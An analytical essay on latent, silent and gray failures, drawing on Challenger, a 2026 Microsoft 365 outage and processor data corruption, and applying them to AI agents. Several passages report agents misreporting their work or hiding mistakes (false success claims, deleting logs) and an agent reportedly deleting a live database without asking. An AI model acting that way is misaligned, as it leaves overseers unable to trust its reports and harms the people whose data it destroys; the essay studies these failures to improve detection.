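The sociologist Barry Turner studied why organisations overlook latent weaknesses. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the official inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales. He found that each disaster had an incubation period, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about the danger built up, unnoticed or misunderstood, until a precipitating event made the danger impossible to ignore.

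Turner found that nobody acted sooner because people concentrated on a more obvious problem, dismissed complaints from outsiders, or each held a piece of information that meant little by itself. At Aberfan, a local council engineer had warned about the tip above the school three years before it slid.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people carry on despite seeing warning signs. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she attributed this to the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts departures from what it originally expected. Engineers notice a problem, analyse it, and decide that the risk is acceptable. When nothing bad happens, the result supports their decision, and the next, slightly larger problem looks normal.

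### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings sealed each joint between the segments of its booster rockets. The rings in one joint failed, and hot gas escaped.

In Reason's terms, the latent condition was the joint's design, because the joint tended to open slightly when the booster ignited. The defences included the second ring and the reviews before each launch. The trigger was the cold, which stiffened the rubber. The air was about 2°C, roughly 8°C colder than at any earlier launch.

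The incubation period began in 1977, when tests showed the joint opening, and lasted about nine years. Engineers first found a ring damaged by hot gas after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They had not expected any damage, but they concluded that the ring had enough margin and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. Later damage seemed to fall within what they had already accepted. In Vaughan's account, managers followed NASA's rules for accepting a risk. She rejected the popular explanation that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule.

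All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but this was weaker evidence that the shuttle was safe than it seemed. Even with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight, there would be an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08).

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA questioned the evidence. The discussion had focused on flights with damage to the O-rings, which sealed the booster joints, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights. It found heat damage on all four flights with O-ring temperatures of 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 at 19°C or above. A company that studies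 only the agent runs its users complained about can miss a pattern in the same way.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

From 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, could not reach their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Many other Microsoft 365 services also failed. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations. It also quotes Microsoft's statement that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* says the company confirmed that no AI agents were involved. This section uses the outage as a well-documented example of a latent failure, not of an agent's mistake.

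The latent condition was a defect in the servers that connect users to Exchange Online. Microsoft introduced it in July, when it began rolling out a fix for an earlier problem. The defect could make the queue of processes waiting for a shared resource grow until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that this was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

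For more than three months, the load was low enough that the defect caused no noticeable harm. Then, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the communications app Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers could have handled all three at once without the defect. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue the day before, but 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) confirms that the final report replaces that version.

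When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent its traffic to the others. If all the traffic moves, each remaining server gets twice its normal load when half have failed and five times when 80% have. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives this figure for North America.

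Every defence had a gap. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* report what Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said about them:

| Defence | Why it did not prevent or quickly end the outage |
| --- | --- |
| Load tests before release | Used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer cores |
| Gradual release over several weeks | Nothing went wrong during those weeks |
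| Spare capacity | Was sufficient for healthy servers, but not for servers with the defect |
| Moving traffic away from failed servers | Overloaded the servers that still worked |
| Isolation between groups of servers | Failed because of a separate issue that Lamanna did not describe |
| Tools for reversing a change | Could not quickly undo a change that was months old |

A defence can also contain the latent condition. In September 2020, Microsoft sent a faulty update to its sign-in service. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* explains that updates were supposed to go first to a test group without customer data and then spread over several days. But a hidden defect in the release system sent this one to every group at once, and automatic rollback also failed.

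Turner's account fits the 2026 outage fairly well. The incubation period began in July, and a warning came near its end. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* reports that isolated servers failed in some regions after the Teams traffic moved, about 15 hours before the main outage. Information was also scattered, at least once the crisis began. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage raises questions*, which relays a Reuters report on internal memos, says engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to get a clear picture.

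There is little evidence of Vaughan's normalisation. According to the same memos, Lamanna said the component had experienced roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures. He probably meant that one outage had used up ten years of the downtime Microsoft considers acceptable, though he could have meant that engineers had grown used to small failures over a decade. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone saw signs of this defect between July and November and decided to tolerate them.

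### Latent conditions in accepted agent work

When a user accepts an agent's faulty work, the fault can become a latent condition in the user's own system:

| Accepted work | Latent condition | Defences with a gap | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voucher code | Subtracts the larger discount twice | Tests and the developer's review | An order with two vouchers |
| Backup program | Never runs | Error alarms, which stay silent if the program never starts | A lost file |
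| Merged patient records | Notes on two people in one record | The receptionist's look at the list | A doctor relies on the wrong person's notes |

An agent's mistake does not fit neatly into either of Reason's two categories, active and latent failures. The agent does the work directly, as a pilot or nurse does, but the effects of its mistake may come months later. Some unnoticed failures are not latent, because the harm starts early. The gym's billing code, for example, overcharges the first member who is owed a refund. A company can look for the conditions that would trigger a dormant fault, but it needs to check the results to find a fault that is already doing harm.

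Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance applies to the people who supervise agents. A team might at first require someone to read every change, then let small changes through unread when it is busy. If no problem comes to light, leaving small changes unread becomes normal practice, even though a month without noticed problems is weak evidence that those changes have no hidden defects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

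Agents produce changes much faster than the engineers in these accidents did. If a program gains λ silent defects a week and each stays there for D weeks on average, the number present at any time settles at about

L = λ × D

If a program gains two new defects a week and each remains for an average of ten weeks before someone removes it, the program contains about 20 defects at a time. If agents triple the number of changes and nothing else improves, it will contain about 60. Agents can also find and fix defects, which would shorten the average time to removal, so the total need not rise.

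In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the software developer Chris Woodruff (2026) argues that reviewers are already falling behind. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily had 242.7% more production incidents per proposed change. This evidence is second-hand, and those teams' changes may simply have been larger. Woodruff concedes that nobody can attribute any outage, including those of November, to AI-written code.

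The same agent also works for many customers. If 1,000 gyms each hire a different programmer, and each programmer has a 1% chance of getting refunds wrong, about ten gyms will have the fault. If all 1,000 use an agent that handles refunds in the same way, there might be a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all do. The average is still ten, but the worst case is much more severe. Each gym would see only its own odd bill, so the evidence would be as scattered as in Turner's disasters.

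Microsoft had a similar problem because the servers that took over the traffic had the same defect as the ones that failed. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company plans to divide its servers into smaller zones to limit how far a failure can spread. An agent's developer can release a new version to a few customers first, but this helps only if the fault appears before everyone else gets the new version.

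An agent, unlike the Challenger's passive joint, can also misreport its own work. If it reports that "all tests pass", the user may check the work less closely. One false report can weaken several defences at once if the user, a reviewing agent and a later investigator all rely on it. However, the trajectory usually records what the agent did, and investigators of older accidents rarely had such a complete record.

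This matters more if agents also respond to emergencies. Business Today reports that Microsoft plans to have agents help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems. Some people want agents to make repairs as well. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but fears an incident in which an agent's failed repairs make things worse before a person steps in. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's attempts to fix it. Hochstein offers no data for this argument, but Microsoft's engineers had trouble with a fault even without an agent's repairs to account for.

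### Hindsight and prediction

Critics object that the layered model explains accidents afterwards but predicts little. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) turned it into a checklist for aviation investigators in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They complained that Reason never defined what the holes are in everyday operations. An investigator who knows how an accident ended can nearly always find a defence that failed. Organisations without accidents have gaps too, but fewer people look for them. For example, many companies probably test software on older machines and never have a day-long outage.

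Turner's incubation period has the same weakness, since it can be recognised only after the disaster. Vaughan argued that the warnings about Challenger look much clearer in hindsight than they did to the engineers, who often saw damage on one flight and none on the next.

Reason replied that organisations can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, even if they cannot foresee the particular mistake that would set one off. He helped develop Tripod-Delta, a survey method for the oil company Shell that rates areas such as design, maintenance and training before anything goes wrong. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzée and Le Coze (2020) also defend the model as a useful way of thinking about accidents and argue that some critics misread it.

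These replies are reasonable, but they limit the model to suggesting where to look for problems. A company cannot predict from a poor maintenance score whether or when an accident will happen.

Companies that use agents can get closer to a prediction by planting faults, as Wu did to test the assistant's checks, and counting how many get past every defence. But this measures only the kinds of fault and the conditions that somebody thinks to test. For example, Microsoft tested its servers under heavy load, but on machines with too few cores to show the problem.

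## Silent data corruption and gray failures in computing

The servers in Microsoft's outage eventually stopped responding, so engineers knew something was wrong. A computer can also keep running while producing wrong results. Engineers who run large data centres have several ways of catching these errors, and some could help with agents.

### How a processor gets a sum wrong

A processor stores a number as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. In binary, 40 is 101000, or 32 + 8. If a defective circuit turns the first 1 into a 0, the result is 8. The processor has no correct answer to compare this result with, so it reports no error and the program continues with 8.

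Silent data corruption occurs when a computer produces a wrong result or alters data without signaling an error. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer scientists, some of the chips that cause it leave the factory with defects that the manufacturer's tests missed. Others become defective with age or differ slightly in their timing.

A single wrong value can destroy a file even if every later step works correctly. Suppose an online archive compresses a customer's contract to save space:

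| Step | What happens | What the checks show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | The processor calculates the contract's size as zero, so the program writes an empty file | No error |
| Storage | The archive saves the empty file | The file is intact |
| Replication | Two other data centres copy the empty file | All three copies agree |
| Clean-up | The program deletes the uncompressed original | A compressed version exists |
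| Months later | The customer opens the contract and finds nothing | No trace of a fault in the logs |

The example resembles a case that Meta published in 2021. One of Meta's machines occasionally calculated a file's size as zero, so a database lost files (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). Such faults can take engineers months to trace. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), a study of testing methods, explains that the errors leave no record in system logs and can cause problems in systems far from the original defect.

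### How many processors are faulty

Meta reported finding hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. In the same year, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. (A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and most processors have several.) Neither company gave exact numbers.

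Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud for silent data corruption over 32 months. They found that 3.61 per 10,000 were faulty, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. Tests before the processors went into service found 90% of the faulty ones, but some of the rest also passed several rounds of later tests.

Computer Architecture Today gives a higher rate, roughly one in 1,000 processors, for Meta, Google and Alibaba together. Differences between chips could explain the gap, since the rate at Alibaba varied from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 depending on the processor's design, and newer designs were not more reliable. Nvidia's graphics chips and the AI chips of Google and Meta also corrupt data silently, according to the blog, but it gives no rate for them. We can't infer from the figures for ordinary processors how often silent corruption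 occurs in clusters that train AI models.

A few faulty processors can do a lot of damage. When Wang and colleagues reran the tests that faulty processors had failed, about half of the processor-test combinations produced errors more than once a minute. Other errors were much harder to reproduce. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, which is within its normal temperature range, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors.

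### Checksums and repeated calculations

A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from a piece of data and stores with it. Any program that later reads the data calculates the number again. If a bit has changed on the disk or the network, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. An end-to-end checksum covers the whole path from the program that creates the data to the program that uses it, and requires only a short calculation at each end.

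But a checksum can only show that data has not changed since the program calculated the checksum. In the archive example, the checksum of the empty file would be correct. The processor can also miscalculate the checksum. At Alibaba, faulty processors did this with intact data, and the application kept requesting the same data.

Erasure coding, another common protection, can spread the damage. It stores extra information from which a system can rebuild lost blocks of data, but it does not check whether the surviving blocks are correct, so the system may use a corrupted block to rebuild a lost one.

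Doing the calculation twice can catch errors that occur before the checksum is computed. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a third calculation can show which. This doubles or triples the computing work, which Wang and colleagues consider too much for most applications because so few processors are faulty, though it may suit a few critical applications.

Repeating the work on the same core may not reveal an error. *Issue #273* of SRE Weekly, a newsletter for reliability engineers, quotes a case from Google in which a core always made the same error when it encrypted data. Decrypting on that core reversed the error and returned the original text, but decrypting on any other core produced gibberish. Even a different processor is not a fully independent check, because processors from the same batch may share a weakness.

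Another option, which takes less computation, is to check whether a result looks plausible. Some programs predict a range for each result and raise an alarm if the result falls outside it. But at Alibaba, most errors in numbers with decimals were tiny. In the common 64-bit format, 99.9% of the errors changed the number by less than 0.02%, so the wrong results would usually look plausible.

### Testing the machines

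Companies also give processors calculations with known answers. Alibaba's regular method took 10.55 hours per processor every three months, about 0.5% of its time. A processor can become faulty between two rounds, and a test may fail to trigger the fault. Let T be the time between tests and c the chance that a test catches the fault. If faults start at random times and each test has the same independent chance of success, the average detection delay is

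D = T/2 + T × (1 − c)/c

With tests every three months, a fault goes undetected for an average of 1.5 months if the test always catches it and 4.5 months if the test catches it half the time. A cool test had almost no chance of catching the fault in the processor that failed only above 59°C, so that fault could have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

Alibaba spent much of its testing time on tests that found nothing. In one group of tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 tests detected no faults. Wang and colleagues designed a system that gives more time to tests that have found faults before and keeps processors from getting too hot. It cut a round of testing to about an hour and found a larger share of the known errors than the old method did in the six faulty processors used for the comparison. However, the system could miss a new kind of fault that shows up only in a test it has cut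 short.

Meta also runs short tests while its machines do their normal work. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that these tests would find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days. Only the company's other tests, which run on each machine about every six months, could find the remaining 30%. By the formula above, the average delay for that 30% is at least three months. These percentages exclude corruptions that neither kind of test can find.

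Researchers have not settled on a solution. Wang and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the Alibaba study, still call existing strategies inefficient in a later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*. *ITHICA* (2026), from Stanford University and Google, proposes checking instructions within a running program.

### Gray failure

Sometimes a system's users can easily see a fault that its monitoring software misses. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one type, a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on Microsoft's hardware) had severe network problems. Azure's failure detector relied on a regular "heartbeat" signal from the machine, which travelled through the host computer instead of the faulty network connection, so the detector kept reporting the machine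 as healthy until a customer complained.

Huang and colleagues define gray failure by this difference between what users experience and what the detector reports:

| | Detector reports health | Detector reports a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users notice no problem | No failure | Early warning or false alarm |
| At least one user has a problem | Gray failure | Ordinary failure, such as a crash |

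A gray failure can do more harm than a crash. Data centres have several central switches so that traffic can go around one that breaks. But if a switch stays on and randomly loses data, traffic keeps flowing through it. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers, and the data for each passes through one of n switches at random. The chance that the request uses the faulty switch is

P = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

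If a request goes to 20 servers, and each message crosses one of four switches at random, the request has a 99.7% chance of crossing any given switch. One faulty switch can therefore delay nearly every request. Adding switches can make delays more likely, because it raises the chance that at least one switch has this kind of fault.

Huang and colleagues recommend measuring more than a heartbeat, sending test traffic that resembles what customers do, and combining reports from many machines. They accept that monitoring will still miss some failures, because a cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its service, and too much test traffic can overload a system that is already struggling. They also judge, from experience at Microsoft, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but the paper gives no count to support this.

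The idea fits some agent failures well. When a programmer quietly rewrites an agent's faulty code, the programmer knows about the problem, but the developer's telemetry may show an accepted change. In the case of the clinic's faulty merge, however, the receptionist noticed no problem and the log recorded none, so it would fall under "no failure" in the table. If a developer found out everything that users noticed, they would learn about the rewritten code but not about the merge.

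### Broken guarantees without an error

Software can also fail silently on a healthy processor. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines 109 failures in which a system broke one of its guarantees but kept running without an error. The failures occurred in nine widely used systems, including databases and file systems that run across many machines.

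One of these systems, ZooKeeper, helps programs keep track of each other. A program can create a temporary record there, which ZooKeeper should delete when the program disconnects. In one failure, a program crashed but its record remained, so other programs kept trying to connect to it. Another system, Kafka, passes messages between programs. It confirmed that it had saved some messages and then lost them. Lou and colleagues call this a "false success", and it resembles the refund that an agent reports but never issues.

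Silent violations made up an average of 39% of the failures sampled from each system. The sample came from bug reports, so it excludes violations that nobody noticed.

In 73% of the cases, at least one existing test already covered the broken guarantee. But developers often write a test to confirm that they have fixed a particular bug, and the same guarantee can fail again for a different reason. In one case, copying a single line of setup from one test into another would have exposed the new bug.

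A single check may also run before the failure occurs. In 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. For example, a file system may correctly store copies of a file on separate racks, then put them all on the same rack after some machines fail.

In 34 cases, users described how they had discovered the problem. Each time, they had noticed something odd elsewhere, such as an error in another request or a folder that should no longer have existed. Lou and colleagues warn against relying on people to notice such signs, because they do not watch their systems all the time and may look at the wrong signals.

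One defence is to make silent failures visible. Programmers can write assertions, conditions that must hold for the program to continue, but usually switch these off in the released version. The database MongoDB keeps many of them on, which means some users experience crashes. Silent violations made up only 20% of its sampled failures, the lowest share of the nine systems, but MongoDB differs from the others in many ways, so the assertions may not be the whole reason.

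Lou and colleagues also built Oathkeeper, which runs the test for a past bug on the program before and after the repair and infers from the difference which rule the bug broke. It then checks that rule while the program is in use. Oathkeeper detected six of seven later failures and slowed the systems by an average of 1.27%. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer tool that detected 15 of 20 failures. Both teams tested their tools on failures that people had already found, so the tools might do worse on those that nobody has noticed yet.

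### Which defences work for agents

A checksum works well because there is a clear standard for the data, which should be the same as before. Some parts of an agent's work have an equally clear standard. When the clinic's agent merges duplicates, a program can compare checksums of all the other records before and after to confirm that none has changed. But the checksums cannot show whether two merged records belonged to the same person. If they did not, the clinic's storage would preserve the incorrect record like any other, and each backup would copy it.

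Repeating the work is a weaker check for agents than for processors. Two healthy processors should get exactly the same sum, but two agents can write different programs that both work, so a difference does not prove a mistake. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since two runs of the gym's agent could both overlook refunds because the request never mentioned them. The agent systems that Bai and colleagues tested all ran on the same model, and they sometimes produced the same kind of security flaw. A different model may be a better check, for the same reason that a different core is, but it would still be working from the same incomplete request.

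Repeating the work may still be better value for agents, because they make mistakes more often. As an invented example, suppose a second run costs $1. If one result in 10,000 is wrong and the second run exposes every error, each error found costs $10,000. If an agent gets one task in 20 wrong and the second run exposes only half of the errors, each error found costs $40. Someone must also spend time working out which result is right.

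Many developers also test agents on tasks with known answers. But an agent may do well on short, tidy tasks and fail in a long session with messy data, just as a processor can pass every test until it gets hot. Finding a fault helps less with agents than with processors. Alibaba can remove a faulty processor and move its work to a healthy one, but a fault in an agent's model is in every copy of that model.

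Checking a system's guarantees seems to carry over best to AI agents. A shop could check that every refund its agent announces has a matching payment, and an office could check each morning that last night's backup exists. These checks don't depend on what the agent reports or how it did the work, but somebody has to know the rule. The clinic could forbid merging patients with different dates of birth, but, like Wu, it might think of the right check only after a failure.

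## Are the most harmful failures the least visible?

A processor that gets sums wrong can do more damage than one that stops working, because engineers replace the one that stops. Agents that fail unnoticed may likewise do more damage than agents that crash. Wu writes that the most damaging failures in production systems are not crashes, but Wu's summary of the 22 incidents lists how long the failures stayed hidden, not how much harm they did.

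### Three separate claims

Someone who says that the worst failures are invisible could mean any of three things:

- Most failures are invisible.
- An invisible failure does more harm, on average, than a visible one.
- Invisible failures cause most of the total harm.

Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of chatbot failures were invisible. That figure measures only how common invisible failures are, so it does not imply that they are worse on average or that they cause most of the harm. The table shows three invented agents with 100 failures each, and measures harm in arbitrary units.

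| | Harm from invisible failures | Harm from visible failures | Worse on average | Worse in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 80 × 1 = 80 | 20 × 10 = 200 | Visible | Visible |
| Agent B | 80 × 5 = 400 | 20 × 10 = 200 | Visible | Invisible |
| Agent C | 10 × 20 = 200 | 90 × 5 = 450 | Invisible | Visible |

Let p be the share of failures that are invisible, and let h_i and h_v be the average harm from an invisible and a visible failure. Invisible failures cause most of the total harm if

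p × h_i > (1 − p) × h_v

If p is 79%, this holds unless a visible failure does at least 3.8 times as much harm as an invisible one. If p is 50%, as in Potts and Sudhof's longer conversations, it holds only if invisible failures do more harm on average. So the answer depends heavily on how harmful visible failures are relative to invisible ones, which their study did not measure.

### Why hidden failures might do more harm

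Users correct many of the failures they notice, so unnoticed ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose an agent leaves 100 faults in a program. Users notice half of them in the first week and repair 90% of those. That leaves five noticed faults and 50 unnoticed ones, so 91% of the remaining faults are unnoticed.

Data on ordinary software bugs fit this picture. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that developers fix many faults on the same day or within a week, while most of the others last much longer, up to a few months or years. But this argument is about the number of faults, and the 50 unnoticed faults in the example could all be trivial.

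A stronger argument is that harm builds up over time. If a failure does h units of harm an hour and lasts for D hours, the total is

H = h × D

A failure that does 1,000 units of harm an hour and is stopped after two hours does 2,000 units. One that does 10 units an hour but lasts for 60 days does 14,400, about seven times as much. Its total harm passes that of the more severe failure after 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

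This fits the gym's billing code well, since each new refund adds another wrong bill. Other failures do not do harm at a steady rate. Wu's missing backups, for example, would have mattered only if the original files had been lost. The result also depends on the numbers. If the obvious failure did 10,000 units of harm an hour, it would do 20,000 in two hours, more than the hidden one did in 60 days.

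The argument also doesn't show that serious mistakes are harder to see. Two identical mistakes can do very different amounts of harm if someone notices one sooner. Finding failures earlier would then reduce harm even if severity and visibility were otherwise unrelated.

An agent can also make its own mistake harder to find, for example by deleting a log or reporting that a failed job succeeded. Wu's incident reports had to identify both the failure's trigger and its "concealer", whatever had kept people from noticing it. If agents concealed serious mistakes more often than small ones, the worst failures would tend to be the least visible, but the little evidence available suggests the opposite. In Advani's AppWorld data, false claims of success made up a smaller share of failures on shopping tasks, which involve orders and payments, than on music tasks, though the tasks also differed in other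 ways.

### Why the worst failures might be easier to notice

Some harm is too large to miss, even without an audit. In April 2026, Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. According to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*, the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and it had decided to fix a problem with login credentials without asking. PocketOS's systems were down for more than 30 hours. The story rests on Crane's account, and some commentators said that user error could not be ruled out.

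Harm that affects many people also has more chances of being noticed. If k people are affected and each has an independent chance q of noticing and reporting the problem, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1%, the chance is 5% if the failure affects five people and 99% if it affects 500.

People are also more likely to react to a serious failure. A user might silently correct a misspelled heading but complain about a missing chapter. Researchers who judge visibility by users' reactions, as Potts and Sudhof do, will therefore count as invisible many failures that users noticed but thought too small to mention.

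These are good reasons to doubt that invisible failures are worse on average, but they have limits. If an agent overcharges a million customers by ten cents each, the total is $100,000, and q may be close to zero because almost nobody checks a bill that closely.

Destructive actions can also go unnoticed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", and 51.3% of its cases involve deleting, wiping or truncating data. Because these cases were chosen for a benchmark, the percentage doesn't measure how often agents delete data in everyday use. In one case, a script erases the earlier entries in a log file. Nobody may open an old log for months, whereas PocketOS noticed its loss quickly because its customers were using the database.

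Even the PocketOS incident, in which the deletion was obvious, may have involved a hidden weakness. In Crane's first account, the deletion left no usable backup, and IBTimes UK cites a report that the backups were deleted along with the database. If so, the backups were already at risk before the agent acted, and the deletion did more damage because nobody had corrected the problem.

### An experiment with obvious and hidden faults

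Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two kinds of fault directly, although the observer was the agent, not a user. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each faulted run, a tool failed once by timing out, disappearing, rejecting a renamed parameter, or returning a plausible but wrong value. Only the wrong value came without an error message.

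Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which Kraishan had introduced no fault, so in some of the 58.8% they were probably not reacting to the wrong value.

A disappearing tool did more damage than a wrong value, which was harder to notice. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool disappeared, the final state matched that of a fault-free run only 39.9% of the time. The other faults, including the wrong value, made no clear difference to how often the final states matched.

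This is evidence against a simple rule that hidden faults do more damage. But the experiment limited the damage hidden faults could do, because each occurred only once and left the stored data intact. Comparing the final state would also miss some kinds of harm, such as an agent telling a customer the wrong price.

### Severity and detection in risk analysis

Engineers often rate the severity of a failure separately from how easy it is to detect. They do this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as a bottom-up method for predicting the effects of component failures. The team lists the ways in which each part could fail and gives each one a score, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

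RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

These invented scores show how it works for an agent:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a live database | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Merges two patients' records | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Leaves a confusing comment in code | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90 |

The deleted database gets a high detection score because in FMEA the score depends on whether existing checks would catch a failure before it does harm, and nobody can step in within nine seconds. A failure can therefore get a high score even if everyone notices it afterwards, as they do with a missing database.

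The table also shows a weakness of the method, which gives a confusing comment the same priority as a deleted database. In 2019, the American and German car industries published an FMEA handbook that replaced the product of the scores with tables giving more weight to severity. The scores are also subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to make them less subjective, but finds that language models score inconsistently and need a person to check them.

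Some risk ratings for agents include detectability in severity. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) counts "detectability before harm occurs" as one of four criteria for severity. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but such ratings can't be used to test whether severe failures are harder to detect, because being hard to detect already raises a failure's severity rating. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis to agents by multiplying severity, probability and exposure, and leaves detection out of the score.

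### The accident pyramid

If the worst failures are rare or hidden, a developer may hope to estimate their number from common, minor ones. Safety managers have long done something similar. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw these numbers as a pyramid. Many managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would also reduce severe ones.

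Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that Heinrich's original records are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. They also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Preventing slips and cuts, for example, does little to stop a tank from overflowing with fuel. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refinery processes were safe.

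The pyramid has some support. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that minor injuries at a site helped predict later deaths there. This does not establish a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths. It also does not show that preventing minor injuries prevents deaths, because badly run mines may have more of both.

For agents, the inference is reasonable only if the minor and severe failures have the same cause. An agent that ignores error messages may fail to send both reminders and refunds, so unsent reminders are a useful warning. But an agent that makes fewer formatting mistakes may be no less likely to delete a database. Complaints are an even weaker basis. If a new interface made minor failures easier to see, complaints would rise and anyone relying on the pyramid would expect more disasters, even though the agent had not changed.

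### What software bugs show

Decades of software bug records might show whether severe faults take longer to find. The most relevant figures weakly suggest that they are found sooner. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a 2017 study by Li and Paxson in which bugs that posed a security risk lasted a median of 438 days, while other bugs lasted longer.

Security bugs are not always more harmful than ordinary ones, though, and these lifespans end when a bug is repaired, not when it is discovered. People also search for security bugs deliberately and may repair them faster. The figures may therefore reflect deliberate searching more than any tendency of serious bugs to surface on their own.

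*SyzRetrospector* (2024) examined 559 bugs found by Syzbot, an automated testing system, and estimated that they had stayed hidden for an average of 331 days. This shows that long delays are common even with automated testing, but the average does not show whether severe bugs stayed hidden longer than others.

*SoK* (2026) measured how long operating-system kernel developers took to fix a bug after its first recorded crash. The median was 111 days for bugs that made the system hang and 57 days for those that corrupted its state, but 26 days for null-pointer errors, which usually leave a clear trace near the cause. Bugs with obscure symptoms can therefore last longer even after someone has found them. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that more severe types of bug were not always fixed faster, so severity does not seem to reliably offset this delay.

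These records also leave out bugs that nobody has found, whether harmless or serious.

### What agent data show

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question for agents. It used Reddit posts to identify 23 kinds of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each user rated five kinds, so each kind got 14 to 17 ratings.

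The more serious participants considered a kind of failure, the harder they tended to think it was to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included getting around security controls, acting without required permission, and misreporting completed work.

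The correlation is strong, but it is between participants' opinions. They may have rated a failure as serious partly because it seemed hard to notice, which would produce a correlation even if hard-to-notice failures did no more harm than others.

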